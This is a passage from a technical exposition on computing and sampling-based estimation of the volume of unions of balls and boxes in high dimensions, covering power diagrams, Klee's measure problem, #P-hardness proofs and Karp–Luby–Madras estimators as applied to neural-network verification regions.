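The constant factors matter, but in ten dimensions the exact limit on the number of corners is still about 1.6 × 10^13, which would take half a year to process. Each corner also stands for an overlap of eleven balls, whose volume is much harder to calculate than that of a lens formed by two balls.

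A method that divides the union differently still has the same growth if it must process every part of the union's surface. Duan, Quan and Stamm (2020), in *A boundary-partition-based Voronoi diagram of d-dimensional balls*, assign each point of the union to the nearest part of its surface instead of to a ball. For three discs, this produces three circular sectors and a polygon, like the half-discs and the large triangle in the example above, without constructing power cells. But *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams* (2007) proves that the surface of a union of n balls can have of the order of n^⌊(d+1)/2⌋ parts, which equals n^⌈d/2⌉. The proof covers a family of distance measures, including the ordinary one.

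These are worst cases. Edelsbrunner notes that the dual complex is much smaller than the limit for most distributions of balls. *Computing minimal interpolants in $C^{1,1}(\mathbb{R}^d)$* (2014), which uses power diagrams to fit smooth functions to data, calls the worst case "rather pessimistic" for higher dimensions. It recommends algorithms whose running time depends on the number of faces that actually exist, such as Quickhull, a general program for finding the faces of polyhedra. Quickhull has no proven limit on its running time but works well in practice. It computes only the diagram, not the volume. The volume programs of Edelsbrunner, of Cazals and colleagues and of the void researchers are for two or three dimensions, so their speed doesn't show how long the calculation would take in ten.

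For an image classifier, the limit n^⌈d/2⌉ is too large to be informative. With n = 1,000 balls and d = 784, it is 10^1176, far more than the 10^301 groups that the balls can form. The shortened formula can then include all of these groups.

Suppose there are n ≤ d + 1 balls with centres in general position. Requiring all n power distances to be equal gives n − 1 linear equations for the d coordinates of a point. There are at least as many unknowns as equations, so a solution always exists, and all n cells meet there. Naiman and Wynn's rule therefore keeps all 2^n − 1 groups. The dual complex leaves out only groups whose cells meet exclusively outside the union. If all n cells meet at a point inside the balls, it also keeps every group.

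This happens even when the overlaps are negligible. For example, if 100 balls of radius r in 784 dimensions have centres that are all 0.3r apart, one point is only 0.21r from every centre. That point lies in every ball, and all 100 cells meet there. The shortened formula therefore has 2^100 − 1 terms, or about 10^30, even though simply adding up the 100 volumes gives an error of at most 0.12 percent.

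Another method is to add up the volumes of the pieces of the power diagram. There are only 100 pieces, but each one is a ball cut by 99 planes, and calculating the exact volume of such a body is also hard in high dimensions.

### Why a few balls are easy in any dimension

High dimension alone does not make the calculation hard. Two centres always lie on a line and three in a plane, whatever the dimension of the space. In general, n centres lie in a flat F of dimension m ≤ n − 1. From any point of F, the union extends equally far in every direction perpendicular to F, so the calculation can handle all those directions in one step.

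Split each point x into its position y within F and its displacement z perpendicular to F, which has d − m coordinates. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from x to a centre cᵢ is ‖y − cᵢ‖² + ‖z‖². The point therefore lies in ball i exactly when

‖z‖² ≤ rᵢ² − ‖y − cᵢ‖².

It lies in the union when this holds for at least one i, or in other words, when ‖z‖² is at most the largest of the right-hand sides:

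g(y) = max over i of (rᵢ² − ‖y − cᵢ‖²).

Now hold y fixed. If g(y) is negative, no ball reaches this position. Otherwise, the permitted displacements z form a ball in d − m dimensions with radius √g(y). The individual balls contribute smaller or equal balls with the same centre, so their union is simply the largest one. Its volume is κ · g(y)^((d−m)/2), where κ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d − m dimensions, given by the formula with the gamma function. Adding up these volumes over all positions y gives

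vol(B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ) = κ · ∫ g(y)^((d−m)/2) dy,

where the integral runs over the part of F on which g is positive. The function g is the smallest power distance with its sign reversed, so the same power diagram appears here, but only within F.

With two balls, this is an integral along a line, and it amounts to the slicing that Yıldırım and Kucherenko use for their test case. Three balls need a two-dimensional integral, whether d is 3 or 784. For three balls of equal radius r, dividing by the volume of one ball removes the very small numbers:

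(volume of the union)/(volume of one ball) = d/(2πr²) · ∫ [g(y)/r²]^((d−2)/2) dy.

For three balls whose centres are 0.1r apart in 784 dimensions, the integral gives a union volume of about 2.59 times that of one ball. Adding up the volumes would give 3, and subtracting the pairwise overlaps without adding back the triple overlap would give about 2.52. With an exponent of 391, the integrand is concentrated within a few multiples of r/28 of the centres, so the only precaution needed is a grid considerably finer than that.

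The method needs far more computation as the number of balls grows. With 100 grid points along each axis, three balls need 10^4 evaluations of g, five need 10^8 and ten need 10^18. Inclusion–exclusion doesn't avoid this problem for ten balls. It has only 1,023 terms, but the term for the overlap of all ten is a nine-dimensional integral of the same kind, with the minimum in place of the maximum. When m equals d, the exponent is zero and the formula reduces to the integral of 1 over the union, which is just the definition of its volume.

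The computing time depends mainly on m, however, which can be small even when there are many balls. Suppose a verifier proves a requirement in a ball around each of 1,000 versions of the same image, each made slightly brighter than the last by adding the same amount to every pixel. All the centres lie on one line, so m = 1 and the planes of the power diagram are parallel. Each piece is a slice of a ball between two of these planes. Its volume is the difference between the volumes of two caps, which the incomplete beta function gives directly. Computing the exact volume of the union of all 1,000 balls in 784 dimensions then takes a fraction of a second.

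The calculation is also easier if the balls fall into separate clusters. Balls in different clusters share no volume, so one can calculate the volume of each cluster separately and add the results. If a thousand balls form clusters of at most three, the integrals have at most two dimensions. The calculation remains hard for a large cluster whose centres spread out in many directions.

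## Could a better exact method avoid the cost, for balls or for cubes?

The power diagram becomes too large in high dimensions, but an exact method that doesn't construct one might need far fewer steps. Complexity theorists have studied how few steps are possible. They know most about boxes with sides parallel to the axes, which include the cubes that most verifiers use.

### Klee's measure problem

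In 1977, Victor Klee asked how quickly a computer can find the total length covered by n overlapping intervals on a line. His method sorts all the endpoints, moves through them from left to right, keeping count of the intervals that contain the current position, and adds up the stretches where the count is at least one. Sorting takes most of the time, which grows as n log n. Jon Bentley extended the problem to higher dimensions in the same year. Finding the volume of a union of n axis-parallel boxes is now called "Klee's measure problem".

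*Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects* (Bringmann and Friedrich, 2010) lists the improvements that followed. Bentley's algorithm takes on the order of n^(d−1) log n steps. Van Leeuwen and Wood removed the logarithmic factor, and in 1988 Overmars and Yap reduced the exponent from d − 1 to d/2 but reintroduced a logarithmic factor. *Klee's measure problem made easy* (Chan, 2013) gives an algorithm without that factor, which takes O(n^(d/2)) time for any fixed d ≥ 3.

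This is less than the time it would take to list the faces of the union, which can number on the order of n^d, so the number of faces is not a lower limit on the running time. In a square, for example, 500 horizontal strips and 500 vertical strips leave about 250,000 holes between them. The total area of the holes is still easy to find, because a point is in a hole exactly when its horizontal position is between the vertical strips and its vertical position is between the horizontal ones. If the vertical strips cover 60 percent of the width and the horizontal strips cover half the height, the holes take up 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent of the square, however many strips there are. Overmars and Yap cut the space into regions in which the boxes look like such strips.

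Cubes allow faster algorithms. Bringmann's *Klee's Measure Problem on Fat Boxes in Time O(n^((d+2)/3))* handles cubes of different sizes in the time stated in its title. Chan later reduced the exponent to (d+1)/3, apart from logarithmic factors, and in three dimensions Agarwal's algorithm takes only n log⁴ n steps. For cubes of equal size, which a verifier produces if it always uses the same radius, Chan's exponent is d/3, again apart from logarithmic factors.

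| Dimension d | General boxes | Cubes of different sizes | Cubes of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.67 | 3.33 |

With these exponents, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a computer doing a million steps per second would need about 32 years for 1,000 general boxes in ten dimensions, 28 hours for cubes of different sizes and less than three hours for cubes of equal size. For MNIST images, where d = 784, even the smallest exponent gives 10^784 steps for 1,000 cubes.

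With few boxes, inclusion–exclusion is the better choice in high dimensions. The overlap of any group of boxes is also a box. Along each axis, it runs from the largest of the lower limits to the smallest of the upper limits, so its volume is the product of d side lengths. Twenty cubes in 784 dimensions give about a million terms and 800 million multiplications, which take a few seconds at most. Forty cubes give about 10^12 terms and would take more than a week at a billion multiplications per second.

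### Lower bounds that lost their basis in 2026

In every dimension above one, the only lower bound proved without further assumptions is on the order of n log n. Stronger bounds are conditional. They show that a faster algorithm for boxes would also solve another problem faster than researchers believed possible.

For general boxes, the other problem was finding a hyperclique. Given N vertices and a list of triples of them, the task is to find K vertices such that every triple among them is on the list. Trying every group of K vertices takes on the order of N^K steps. The 3-uniform hyperclique hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the exponent K.

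Gorbachev and Künnemann (2023), in *Combinatorial Designs Meet Hypercliques*, turn such a search into a question about boxes. The coordinates of a point encode a choice of K vertices. Some boxes cover every point that encodes an inconsistent choice, and others cover every point whose choice includes a triple that is not on the list. Any uncovered point therefore encodes a hyperclique, and the volume of the union shows whether such a point exists. In four dimensions, their best design encodes 40 vertices with about N^21 boxes. If the search needs N^40 steps, then n boxes need about n^(40/21), or n^1.905, steps. The best algorithm takes n² steps. They also obtained exponents of 2.22 in five dimensions and 4.05 in ten, compared with 2.5 and 5 for the best algorithm. In three dimensions, an earlier proof by Künnemann had already matched the best algorithm's exponent of 1.5.

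Two preprints from November 2026 refute the hypothesis. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, find a hyperclique of four vertices in O(N^3.957) steps and give two different proofs that fewer than N^4 steps suffice. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, reaches only N^3.99999, but his method also works for groups larger than triples. Both savings are tiny, but the hypothesis ruled out any saving of this kind. Both preprints relied on AI systems, and Fischer describes his result as "almost entirely due to AI". Preprints can contain errors, but these separate teams reached the same conclusion by different arguments.

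The refutation removes the main reason to think that no faster algorithm for boxes exists, and Fischer lists Klee's measure problem among those for which faster algorithms are again conceivable. It doesn't provide such an algorithm, because the construction turns hypercliques into boxes, not the reverse.

The older *Bringing Order to Special Cases of Klee's Measure Problem* (Bringmann, 2013) showed that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d, even for cubes of equal size, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Under this hypothesis, deciding whether a logical formula has a solution takes time exponential in the number of variables. According to Fischer, OpenAI and Anthropic have independently refuted this hypothesis too.

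According to *Minimum $L_\infty$ Hausdorff Distance of Point Sets Under Translation* (2023), Chan showed that no "combinatorial" algorithm can improve on the exponent d/2 for general boxes if a similar hypothesis about ordinary graphs is true. Combinatorial algorithms are roughly those that avoid fast matrix multiplication. The new hyperclique algorithms use matrix multiplication, so they don't affect this bound.

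For image classifiers, a somewhat smaller exponent would make no difference. An algorithm that takes n^(d/10) steps would still need about 10^235 steps for 1,000 boxes in 784 dimensions. A useful algorithm would need a running time polynomial in both n and d, such as n²d³, and the evidence against such an algorithm doesn't depend on any of the refuted hypotheses.

### Why boxes are #P-hard

Bringmann and Friedrich proved that Klee's measure problem is #P-hard when the dimension is part of the input. An exact algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n and d would therefore imply P = NP, which few researchers expect. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

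The proof starts from a problem about logical formulas. Take d variables, each of which is either true or false, and a formula made of n clauses, such as

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃).

No variable in these formulas is negated, so an assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies a formula if every clause contains at least one true variable. Setting every variable to true always works, but counting the satisfying assignments is #P-hard.

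Bringmann and Friedrich count the assignments that fail, which are those that make every variable in at least one clause false. For each clause, they construct a box with one corner at the origin. The box has side length 1 along the axis of each variable in the clause and 2 along every other axis.

All these boxes lie in a cube of side 2, which consists of 2^d unit cells. Each cell stands for one assignment: variable i is false if the cell lies between 0 and 1 along axis i, and true if it lies between 1 and 2. The box of a clause consists of exactly those cells in which all the clause's variables are false. A cell therefore belongs to the union of the boxes exactly when its assignment makes some clause fail. Since each cell has volume 1,

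vol(union) = the number of assignments that fail,

and subtracting this from 2^d gives the number of satisfying assignments.

In the example, the box for (x₁ or x₂) has sides 1, 1 and 2, and the box for (x₂ or x₃) has sides 2, 1 and 1. Each has volume 2. They overlap in a cube of volume 1, so their union has volume 3, and 8 − 3 = 5 of the eight assignments satisfy the formula. Counting the assignments directly also gives five. If x₂ is true, x₁ and x₃ can have any values, which gives four assignments. If x₂ is false, x₁ and x₃ must both be true, which gives one more.

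Writing down the boxes takes only n · d numbers, so a fast algorithm for the volume would also be a fast algorithm for counting. All coordinates are 0, 1 or 2, and the volume of a single box is easy to compute, so the difficulty comes entirely from the overlaps. Bringmann and Friedrich mention that Suzuki and Ibaraki had already sketched a similar construction but had not concluded from it that the problem is hard.

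### Cubes of equal size

This proof doesn't directly cover verification at one fixed radius, because its boxes have sides of two different lengths. Bringmann gives a construction that fixes this by turning every box into a cube of side 2. It keeps each side that runs from 0 to 2 and extends each side that runs from 0 to 1 so that it runs from −1 to 1. The added parts all lie outside the large cube C, which runs from 0 to 2 along every axis, so nothing changes inside C.

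Two volume calculations now give the number of satisfying assignments, one for the union with C and one for the union without it. Their difference is the volume of the part of C that the other cubes leave uncovered, which equals the number of satisfying assignments. In the example, the two other cubes have volume 8 each and overlap in a volume of 2, so their union has volume 14. C also has volume 8, and they already cover 3 of it, so adding C raises the volume to 14 + 8 − 3 = 19. The difference is again 5.

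A fast program for cubes of equal size could therefore count satisfying assignments by running twice, so this problem is #P-hard too. Neither paper states this, but it follows from combining the two constructions. In a verifier's terms, the cubes have radius r = 1 and centres whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Such a list can arise in verification, because a network that gives the same answer for every input would pass on all of these cubes.

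Computing the volume of a union takes at most about n times as long for cubes of different sizes as for cubes of equal size. Bringmann takes the smallest cube and calculates how much of it no other cube covers. Any cube that overlaps it is at least as large, so along each axis it covers either the whole side of the smallest cube or a stretch at one end. It can therefore be replaced by a cube of the smallest size that covers exactly the same part. All the cubes are then equal in size, and two volume calculations give the volume of the uncovered part. The algorithm then removes the smallest cube and repeats the procedure with the original versions of the rest.

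Bringmann also bounds how much easier cubes can be than general boxes. A general box has two free endpoints along each axis, while a box with one corner at the origin has only one. He replaces each axis with two, which turns any set of boxes in d dimensions into boxes with a common corner in 2d dimensions, and these can then be replaced by equal cubes. If the computation for general boxes requires n^(d/2) steps, the best exponent for equal cubes lies between roughly d/4 and the d/3 of Chan's algorithm.

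### What "exact" means for Euclidean balls

If the corners of the boxes have rational coordinates, the volume of their union is a fraction, and a program can print it in full. For balls, this is usually impossible. Two discs of radius 1 with centres 1.2 apart overlap in an area of

2 · arccos(3/5) − 24/25 ≈ 0.8946,

and the decimal expansion never ends. Even a single disc of radius 1 has area π.

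An exact method for balls is therefore one that returns the volume with a guaranteed error below 10^−m, for any m the user chooses. To count as fast, it must run in time polynomial in m, n and d. Random sampling doesn't qualify, because each further digit of accuracy requires about a hundred times as many samples.

The hardness result for boxes doesn't depend on this distinction, because the volume in Bringmann and Friedrich's proof is a whole number. Rounding any estimate with an error below one half therefore gives the exact volume.

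### Are Euclidean balls just as hard?

Bringmann and Friedrich's proof of #P-hardness applies to every class of shapes that includes boxes, so it does not cover Euclidean balls alone. There seems to be no well-known theorem on whether computing the volume of a union of Euclidean balls is #P-hard, although one may exist.

Fu, Gu and Zhao (2018), in *Approximate Set Union via Approximate Randomization*, prove a related result. They show that it is #P-hard to count the lattice points in a union of balls, meaning the points whose coordinates are all whole numbers. Their proof also encodes a formula. In the example above, the clause (x₁ or x₂) fails at the points (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with 0 for false and 1 for true. A ball of radius 1/2 centred at (0, 0, 1/2) contains these two lattice points and no others. The ball for (x₂ or x₃) has its centre at (1/2, 0, 0) and contains (0, 0, 0) and (1,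 0, 0). Together the balls contain three lattice points, one for each assignment that fails. In general, if h variables don't occur in a clause, the centre has the coordinate 1/2 for each of them and the radius is √h/2. (The printed proof gives √h/2 for these coordinates too, but the argument requires 1/2.)

The number of lattice points is a poor guide to the volume. The two balls in the example contain three lattice points but have a combined volume of about 0.99. All three points lie exactly on the surfaces of the balls, so shrinking the radius by a billionth would reduce the count to zero and leave the volume almost unchanged.

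Counting lattice points can be hard even for a single ball, whose volume has a textbook formula. Fu and colleagues point out that a fast way to count lattice points in a four-dimensional ball would break RSA encryption. If n is the product of two distinct odd primes p and q, the number of lattice points at distance exactly √n from the origin is 8(1 + p + q + n). For n = 15, this number is 192, so p + q = 8, and the primes must be 3 and 5. The difficulty of counting lattice points therefore doesn't imply that computing the volume is hard.

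Dyer and Frieze proved that it is #P-hard to calculate the exact volume of a polytope, a body with flat sides, even when the polytope is a cube cut by a single plane. The following argument extends their result to balls, but it is a sketch, not a published proof.

We place the polytope P inside a ball B of radius ρ. A point of B lies outside P exactly when it is on the wrong side of at least one of the planes that bound P. For each plane, we add a ball with a very large radius R on the wrong side, touching the plane at the point closest to the centre of B. Within B, the surface of this large ball is almost flat and departs from the plane by at most ρ²/R. The large balls therefore cover all of B except P and thin slivers along its sides. As with the cubes, we calculate the volume of the union of the large balls, with and without B. The difference is the volume of P plus that of the slivers.

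For example, suppose a square of side 1 lies inside a disc of radius 1, and a disc of radius 1,000 touches each of its four sides from outside. The area of the union of all five discs minus the area of the union of the four large discs is about 1.00017, while the square's area is 1. If the large discs have radius 1,000,000, the difference is about 1.00000017.

Making the error ten times smaller requires a radius ten times as large, which adds only one digit to the input. In Dyer and Frieze's hard cases, the volume of P is a fraction with a known denominator, d! times the product of the whole-number coefficients in the cutting plane's equation. An approximation with polynomially many digits in the size of the input is therefore enough to identify the fraction exactly. Centres and radii may also need rounding, which causes a similarly small error. So a fast exact method for balls, in the sense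 defined above, would solve a #P-hard problem. The cube has 2d sides and there is one cutting plane, so 2d + 2 balls are enough.

The sketch depends on balls of extremely different sizes, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for balls of equal or similar radius, which are more typical of what a verifier produces. It also needs a very large number of correct digits, because the volume of P is found by subtracting volumes that are vastly larger.

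### What hardness leaves open

These results concern the worst case as n and d grow together. If the dimension stays small, Chan's algorithm is fast for boxes, and if there are only a few boxes, inclusion–exclusion is fast in any dimension. The hard cases encode difficult formulas, and a verifier's cubes may not resemble them. For 1,000 cubes in 784 dimensions, checking which pairs overlap takes fewer than 400 million comparisons. If the cubes form 50 separate clusters of 20, inclusion–exclusion gives the exact volume within minutes.

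#P-hardness also rules out only polynomial running times, and only if P and NP differ. In 784 dimensions, an algorithm with 2^√d steps would need just 2^28, or about 270 million. The Exponential Time Hypothesis used to exclude such an algorithm for boxes, because it could decide quickly whether a formula has a solution. If the reported refutations are correct, that objection no longer applies, although this doesn't mean that such an algorithm exists.

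The volume can still be approximated well, even though calculating it exactly is hard. Bringmann and Friedrich's paper also contains a fast sampling method for unions of boxes or balls.

The uncovered volume is harder to estimate. If a formula may contain "not", each clause still corresponds to a box of failing assignments, but the boxes no longer share a corner. These boxes fill the whole cube exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so deciding whether they leave a gap is NP-hard. Any method that estimated the gap's volume to within, say, 50 percent would also have to distinguish a gap of zero from a very small one, so no fast method is likely to work in general. If a verified region fills nearly all of the space, an accurate estimate of its volume may therefore give no reliable estimate of the volume that remains unverified.

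## How well can the volume be estimated by sampling?

The obvious sampling method encloses the region in a box of known volume, picks random points in the box and multiplies the box's volume by the share of points that land in the region. That share is about 0.79 for a disc in the smallest square around it. For a ball in the smallest cube around it, the share is 0.0025 in ten dimensions and about 10^-889 in 784 dimensions.

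If each point has a small probability p of being a hit, a relative error of about η takes roughly 1/(p · η²) points. An error of 1 percent therefore takes about 4 million points in ten dimensions and 10^893 in 784. In 784 dimensions, a program that stopped after a trillion points would have no hits and return a volume of zero. Verified cubes are just as hard to hit, because a cube with r = 0.05 fills at most 10^-784 of the space of images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 60,000 of them fill at most 6 × 10^-780.

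### Drawing the points from the balls

Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Neal Madras published a better method in 1989. They used it to count the elements of overlapping finite sets, and Bringmann and Friedrich adapted it to volumes. The Karp–Luby–Madras method draws its points from the balls themselves, so every point is a hit, and then corrects for the overlaps. If S is the sum of the volumes of all n balls, the simplest version works as follows:

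1. Choose a ball at random, with probability equal to its volume divided by S.
2. Draw a point uniformly from that ball.
3. Count the balls that contain the point, including the one it came from, and call this number k.
4. Record 1/k.
5. Repeat these steps many times, average the recorded values and multiply the average by S.

For step 2, the program draws d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution and treats them as a vector. The density of this distribution depends only on the vector's length, so all directions are equally likely. The program rescales the vector to the length r · u^(1/d), where u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and adds the ball's centre. The exponent 1/d is necessary because the part of the ball within distance t of the centre has a share (t/r)^d of the volume. In 784 dimensions, half of the points land in the outermost 0.09 percent of the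 radius. For a cube, the program draws each coordinate uniformly between its two limits. It can't sample a ball by drawing points from a cube and keeping those that fall in the ball, because practically none would.

Suppose three balls of equal volume V yield 1,000 points, of which 700 lie in one ball, 200 in two and 100 in all three. The average reciprocal is

(700 · 1 + 200 · 1/2 + 100 · 1/3)/1,000 = 0.833,

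and multiplying by S = 3V gives an estimate of 2.5V. The standard error, calculated from the scatter of the reciprocals, is about 0.025V, or 1 percent.

Dividing S by the average count gives a different answer. The average count here is 1.4, so the result would be 3V/1.4, or only 2.14V. The method draws points more often from places that more balls cover, and only the reciprocals of the counts correct for this exactly.

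To see why, consider a tiny patch of volume v that lies in exactly k balls. For any one of these balls, with volume Vᵢ, the probability of choosing the ball and then a point in the patch is (Vᵢ/S) · (v/Vᵢ) = v/S. The ball's own volume cancels, so the total probability over the k balls is k · v/S. Each point drawn from the patch counts as 1/k, so the patch contributes v/S to the expected average, whatever k is. Adding up all the patches in the union gives vol(union)/S, and multiplying by S gives the volume of the union. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average.

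### How many points are enough

A point lies in at most n balls, so the reciprocal of that count is at least 1/n. The average of these reciprocals is therefore also at least 1/n, in any dimension. With 60,000 balls, the method has to estimate a number between 1/60,000 and 1, whereas hit-or-miss sampling may have to estimate one as small as 10^-889.

Because the numbers lie between 1/n and 1, their variance is less than n/4 times the square of their mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average is far from its expected value, n/η² points give a relative error of at most η with probability at least 3/4. For three balls and η = 1 percent, that is 30,000 points. In the invented sample, 1,000 points gave about the same accuracy because the balls overlap only moderately.

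Stopping as soon as the observed scatter looks small can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose 999 of 1,000 balls of volume V coincide and the last one is disjoint from them, so that the union has volume 2V. On average, only one draw in 1,000 comes from the isolated ball, so a sample of 500 points misses it with a probability of 61 percent. When that happens, every reciprocal is 1/999, so the observed scatter is zero and the estimate is about V, half the true volume.

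### Reducing the number of tests

Step 3 takes the most computation because it tests each point against every ball. With n/η² points, that makes n²/η² tests, or 3.6 × 10^13 for 60,000 balls and an error of 1 percent.

Karp, Luby and Madras's refined method avoids counting how many balls contain each sampled point. It picks one of the n balls uniformly at random, tests whether that ball contains the point, and repeats until a test succeeds. If k balls contain the point, each test succeeds with probability k/n, so the expected number of tests is n/k. The number of tests divided by n can therefore replace 1/k. Bringmann and Friedrich's version fixes the total number of tests, T, in advance. If it has finished M points when the tests run out, the estimate is S · T/(n · M), where S is the sum of the balls' volumes.

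This reduces the total to the order of n/η² tests, however much the balls overlap. Heavier overlap makes the average reciprocal smaller, so the method needs more points for the same relative error. But it also makes each test more likely to succeed, so each point takes fewer tests, which cancels out the increase in points.

For n = 60,000 balls and η = 1 percent, n/η² is 6 × 10^8. Each test compares a point's distance from a ball's centre with the ball's radius. This takes about 784 operations for an MNIST image, so the total is about 5 × 10^11 operations, ignoring constant factors. Bringmann and Friedrich prove that T = 24 · ln 2 · (1 + η) · n/η² tests are enough for a success probability of at least 3/4. Their constant is about 17, which gives the following figures for 60,000 balls in 784 dimensions.

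| Relative error η | Tests T | Time at a billion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 × 10^8 | a minute and a half |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10^10 | 2.2 hours |
| 0.1% | 1.0 × 10^12 | 9 days |

The dimension d affects only the time needed for each operation on a ball, which grows in proportion to d. The number of tests does not depend on d.

The simple method can be better than the refined one when the balls overlap little. If no balls overlap, every reciprocal is 1 and the simple method gives the exact answer from a single point, while the refined method's estimate still varies with the number of random tests. If the bound from pairwise overlaps guarantees that the union has at least 90 percent of the summed volume, about 1,100 points, each tested against every ball, give a standard error of at most 1 percent. For 60,000 balls, that is fewer than 70 million tests, roughly a tenth of n/η².

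Fu and colleagues save tests in another way. Their algorithm draws all its points at the start and estimates each point's count k by testing it against a random selection of the sets. A small selection is enough for heavily covered points, so the algorithm handles these first and uses larger selections for the rest in later stages. The tests within each stage can run in parallel, and the number of stages grows only as log n. They prove this for finite sets, where the method could be useful if the sets are stored on many machines.

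### When the volumes or samples are inexact

The method only needs to compute each ball's volume, draw a uniformly random point from the ball and test whether the ball contains a given point. It also works for any other shape that allows these operations. For example, all three are easy for ellipsoids, because an ellipsoid is a stretched ball.

Bringmann and Friedrich's main extension allows small errors in each operation. Their guarantee still holds if the relative error of each volume and the deviation from uniform sampling are each at most η²/(47n), and if the containment test is wrong on at most a fraction η²/(47n²) of each body's volume. For 60,000 balls and η = 1 percent, these limits are about 3.5 × 10^-11 and 6 × 10^-16.

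Ordinary floating-point numbers are not precise enough to meet the second limit in 784 dimensions, where an error of one part in 10^16 in a squared distance can put about 4 × 10^-14 of a ball's volume on the wrong side of its surface. The consequences are minor, since test errors of this size change the simple method's expected result by at most about 0.014 percent.

The extension lets the method handle any convex body for which a program can test whether a point lies inside. This matters if the volume should include only valid images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Trimming a cube to this range leaves a box, but trimming a ball can leave a more complicated convex body whose volume generally has no simple formula. With the sampling algorithms that Bringmann and Friedrich cite, the number of containment tests for such bodies grows as n³d³/η⁴ · (d + 1/η²). For 1,000 trimmed balls in 784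 dimensions and η = 1 percent, that is about 5 × 10^29 tests, even without constants and logarithmic factors, so the method is impractical here although its running time is polynomial.

### Can any method use fewer queries?

For more than three decades, nobody knew whether n/η² was the best possible. The known lower limit was on the order of n + 1/η², which is 70,000 for the example with 60,000 balls, compared with 6 × 10^8 for n/η². *Approximating Klee's Measure Problem and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation* (Bringmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) settled the question by proving that an algorithm that can obtain information about the objects only through the three operations must use them on the order of n/η² times, however much other computation it does.

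The proof starts with two hidden lists of plus and minus signs. An algorithm must look up a fixed share of the signs to tell whether the lists agree in slightly more or slightly fewer than half of their positions. Bringmann and colleagues turn each sign into a rectangle, placed high for a plus and low for a minus. The two rectangles for a position coincide if the signs agree and cover twice the area if they differ, so the area of the union gives the number of agreements. With lists of about 1/η² signs, an area estimate with relative error η is just accurate enough to distinguish the two cases, so an algorithm that produces such an estimate must look up on the order of 1/η² signs.

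The construction makes each sign take n times as many queries to find by cutting every rectangle into n strips and assigning the strips at random to n polygons. A containment test reveals the sign only if it checks the one polygon that received the strip. All the polygons also share a large band, so a random point from a polygon lies outside the band with probability only 1/(n + 1).

This proof doesn't apply to Euclidean balls with known centres and radii, because it uses polygons that look like irregular combs and whose shapes are hidden from the algorithm. The result only means that a faster method for balls would have to use the centres and radii in some way beyond the three operations.

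The same paper does this for boxes. It sorts the boxes into classes of similar shape and lays a grid over each class, with cells about the size of the boxes. The algorithm draws points from the cells that the boxes touch, keeps those that lie in a box and discards any that also lie in a box of a later class, so each part of the union counts only once. It discards few points this way, because boxes of very different shapes share little volume. For a fixed dimension, the running time is on the order of (n + 1/η²) · log^(2d+1) n, so n and 1/η² are now added instead of multiplied.

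The logarithmic factor limits the benefit even in the plane. Bringmann and colleagues promise an improvement when the error η is at most 1/log^(d+1) n. For 60,000 rectangles, with logarithms to base 2, that limit is 0.025 percent. In 784 dimensions, the algorithm is infeasible because a single box can touch up to 3^784 cells, or about 10^374.

The volume of the union is easier to estimate in few dimensions. Bhore, Bringmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic and Streaming Algorithms for Union Volume Estimation* that one can replace each ball with small square or cubic cells and add up the cells, counting each only once. In d dimensions, this takes on the order of 1/η^d cells per ball. At η = 1 percent, that is 10^4 cells for a controller with two inputs and 10^20 for a network with ten.

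### Balls that arrive one at a time

A verifier produces its balls one after another, and a user may want an up-to-date estimate throughout. Meel, Vinodchandran and Chakraborty found a simple way to maintain one in 2021. Their algorithm keeps random points spread over the union at a known density. When a new ball arrives, it deletes all stored points inside that ball and scatters new points over the whole ball at the same density. The estimate is the number of stored points divided by the density.

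For example, at a density of 1,000 points per ball volume V, the first ball receives about 1,000 points. If the second ball overlaps 30 percent of the first, the algorithm deletes about 300 points and adds about 1,000. The resulting total of about 1,700 points gives an estimate of 1.7V. Deleting the old points in the overlap before adding new ones prevents double counting, because each part of the union then holds points only from the latest ball that covers it. If the set becomes too large, the algorithm halves the density by discarding each point with probability 1/2.

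Removing a ball is harder, and it may be necessary if a proof turns out to be faulty. The stored points inside the ball can't all be deleted, because other balls may still cover some of them. Removals may also shrink the union until too few points remain for an accurate estimate. Bhore and colleagues give each stored point a counter for the balls that contain it, delete the point when its counter reaches zero, and draw a new, denser set when too few points remain. To handle new balls as well, they divide the balls into groups of increasing size and merge small groups into larger ones. A second counter records how many balls from smaller groups contain a point, and the estimate uses only points for which this count is zero.

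This algorithm uses only the three operations, so it works for Euclidean balls in any dimension. Its average time per change is at most on the order of log⁵(n/η)/η². For 60,000 balls and η = 1 percent, that is about 6 × 10^10 steps, again ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms. Starting from scratch after every change would be faster, so the algorithm is worthwhile only for much longer lists.

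Another algorithm in the paper estimates the volume of the union of all balls since any chosen time in the sequence, by storing when each sample point was drawn. It also works in any dimension, but its memory use grows with log M, where M is the ratio of the largest volume to the smallest. Bhore and colleagues note that in many applications M is polynomial in n, which keeps log M small. But in 784 dimensions, M is at least 2^784 if one ball has twice the radius of another. The paper's third algorithm handles arrivals and removals with little memory for any convex bodies, including balls, but only if the dimension is a small constant.

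Saving memory is hardly necessary for a verified region of ordinary size. The centres of 60,000 balls in 784 dimensions take up less than 400 megabytes. At η = 1 percent, the sample that replaces them would have on the order of 160,000 points, more than the number of balls.

These running totals are a poor way to measure how much volume one more ball adds. A one percent error in the total volume of 60,000 equal, nearly disjoint balls is about the volume of 600 balls, far more than a single ball can add. A better method is to draw points from the new ball alone and find the fraction that lie outside every earlier ball. With 10,000 points, the standard error is at most half a percent of the new ball's volume.

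### Using the method

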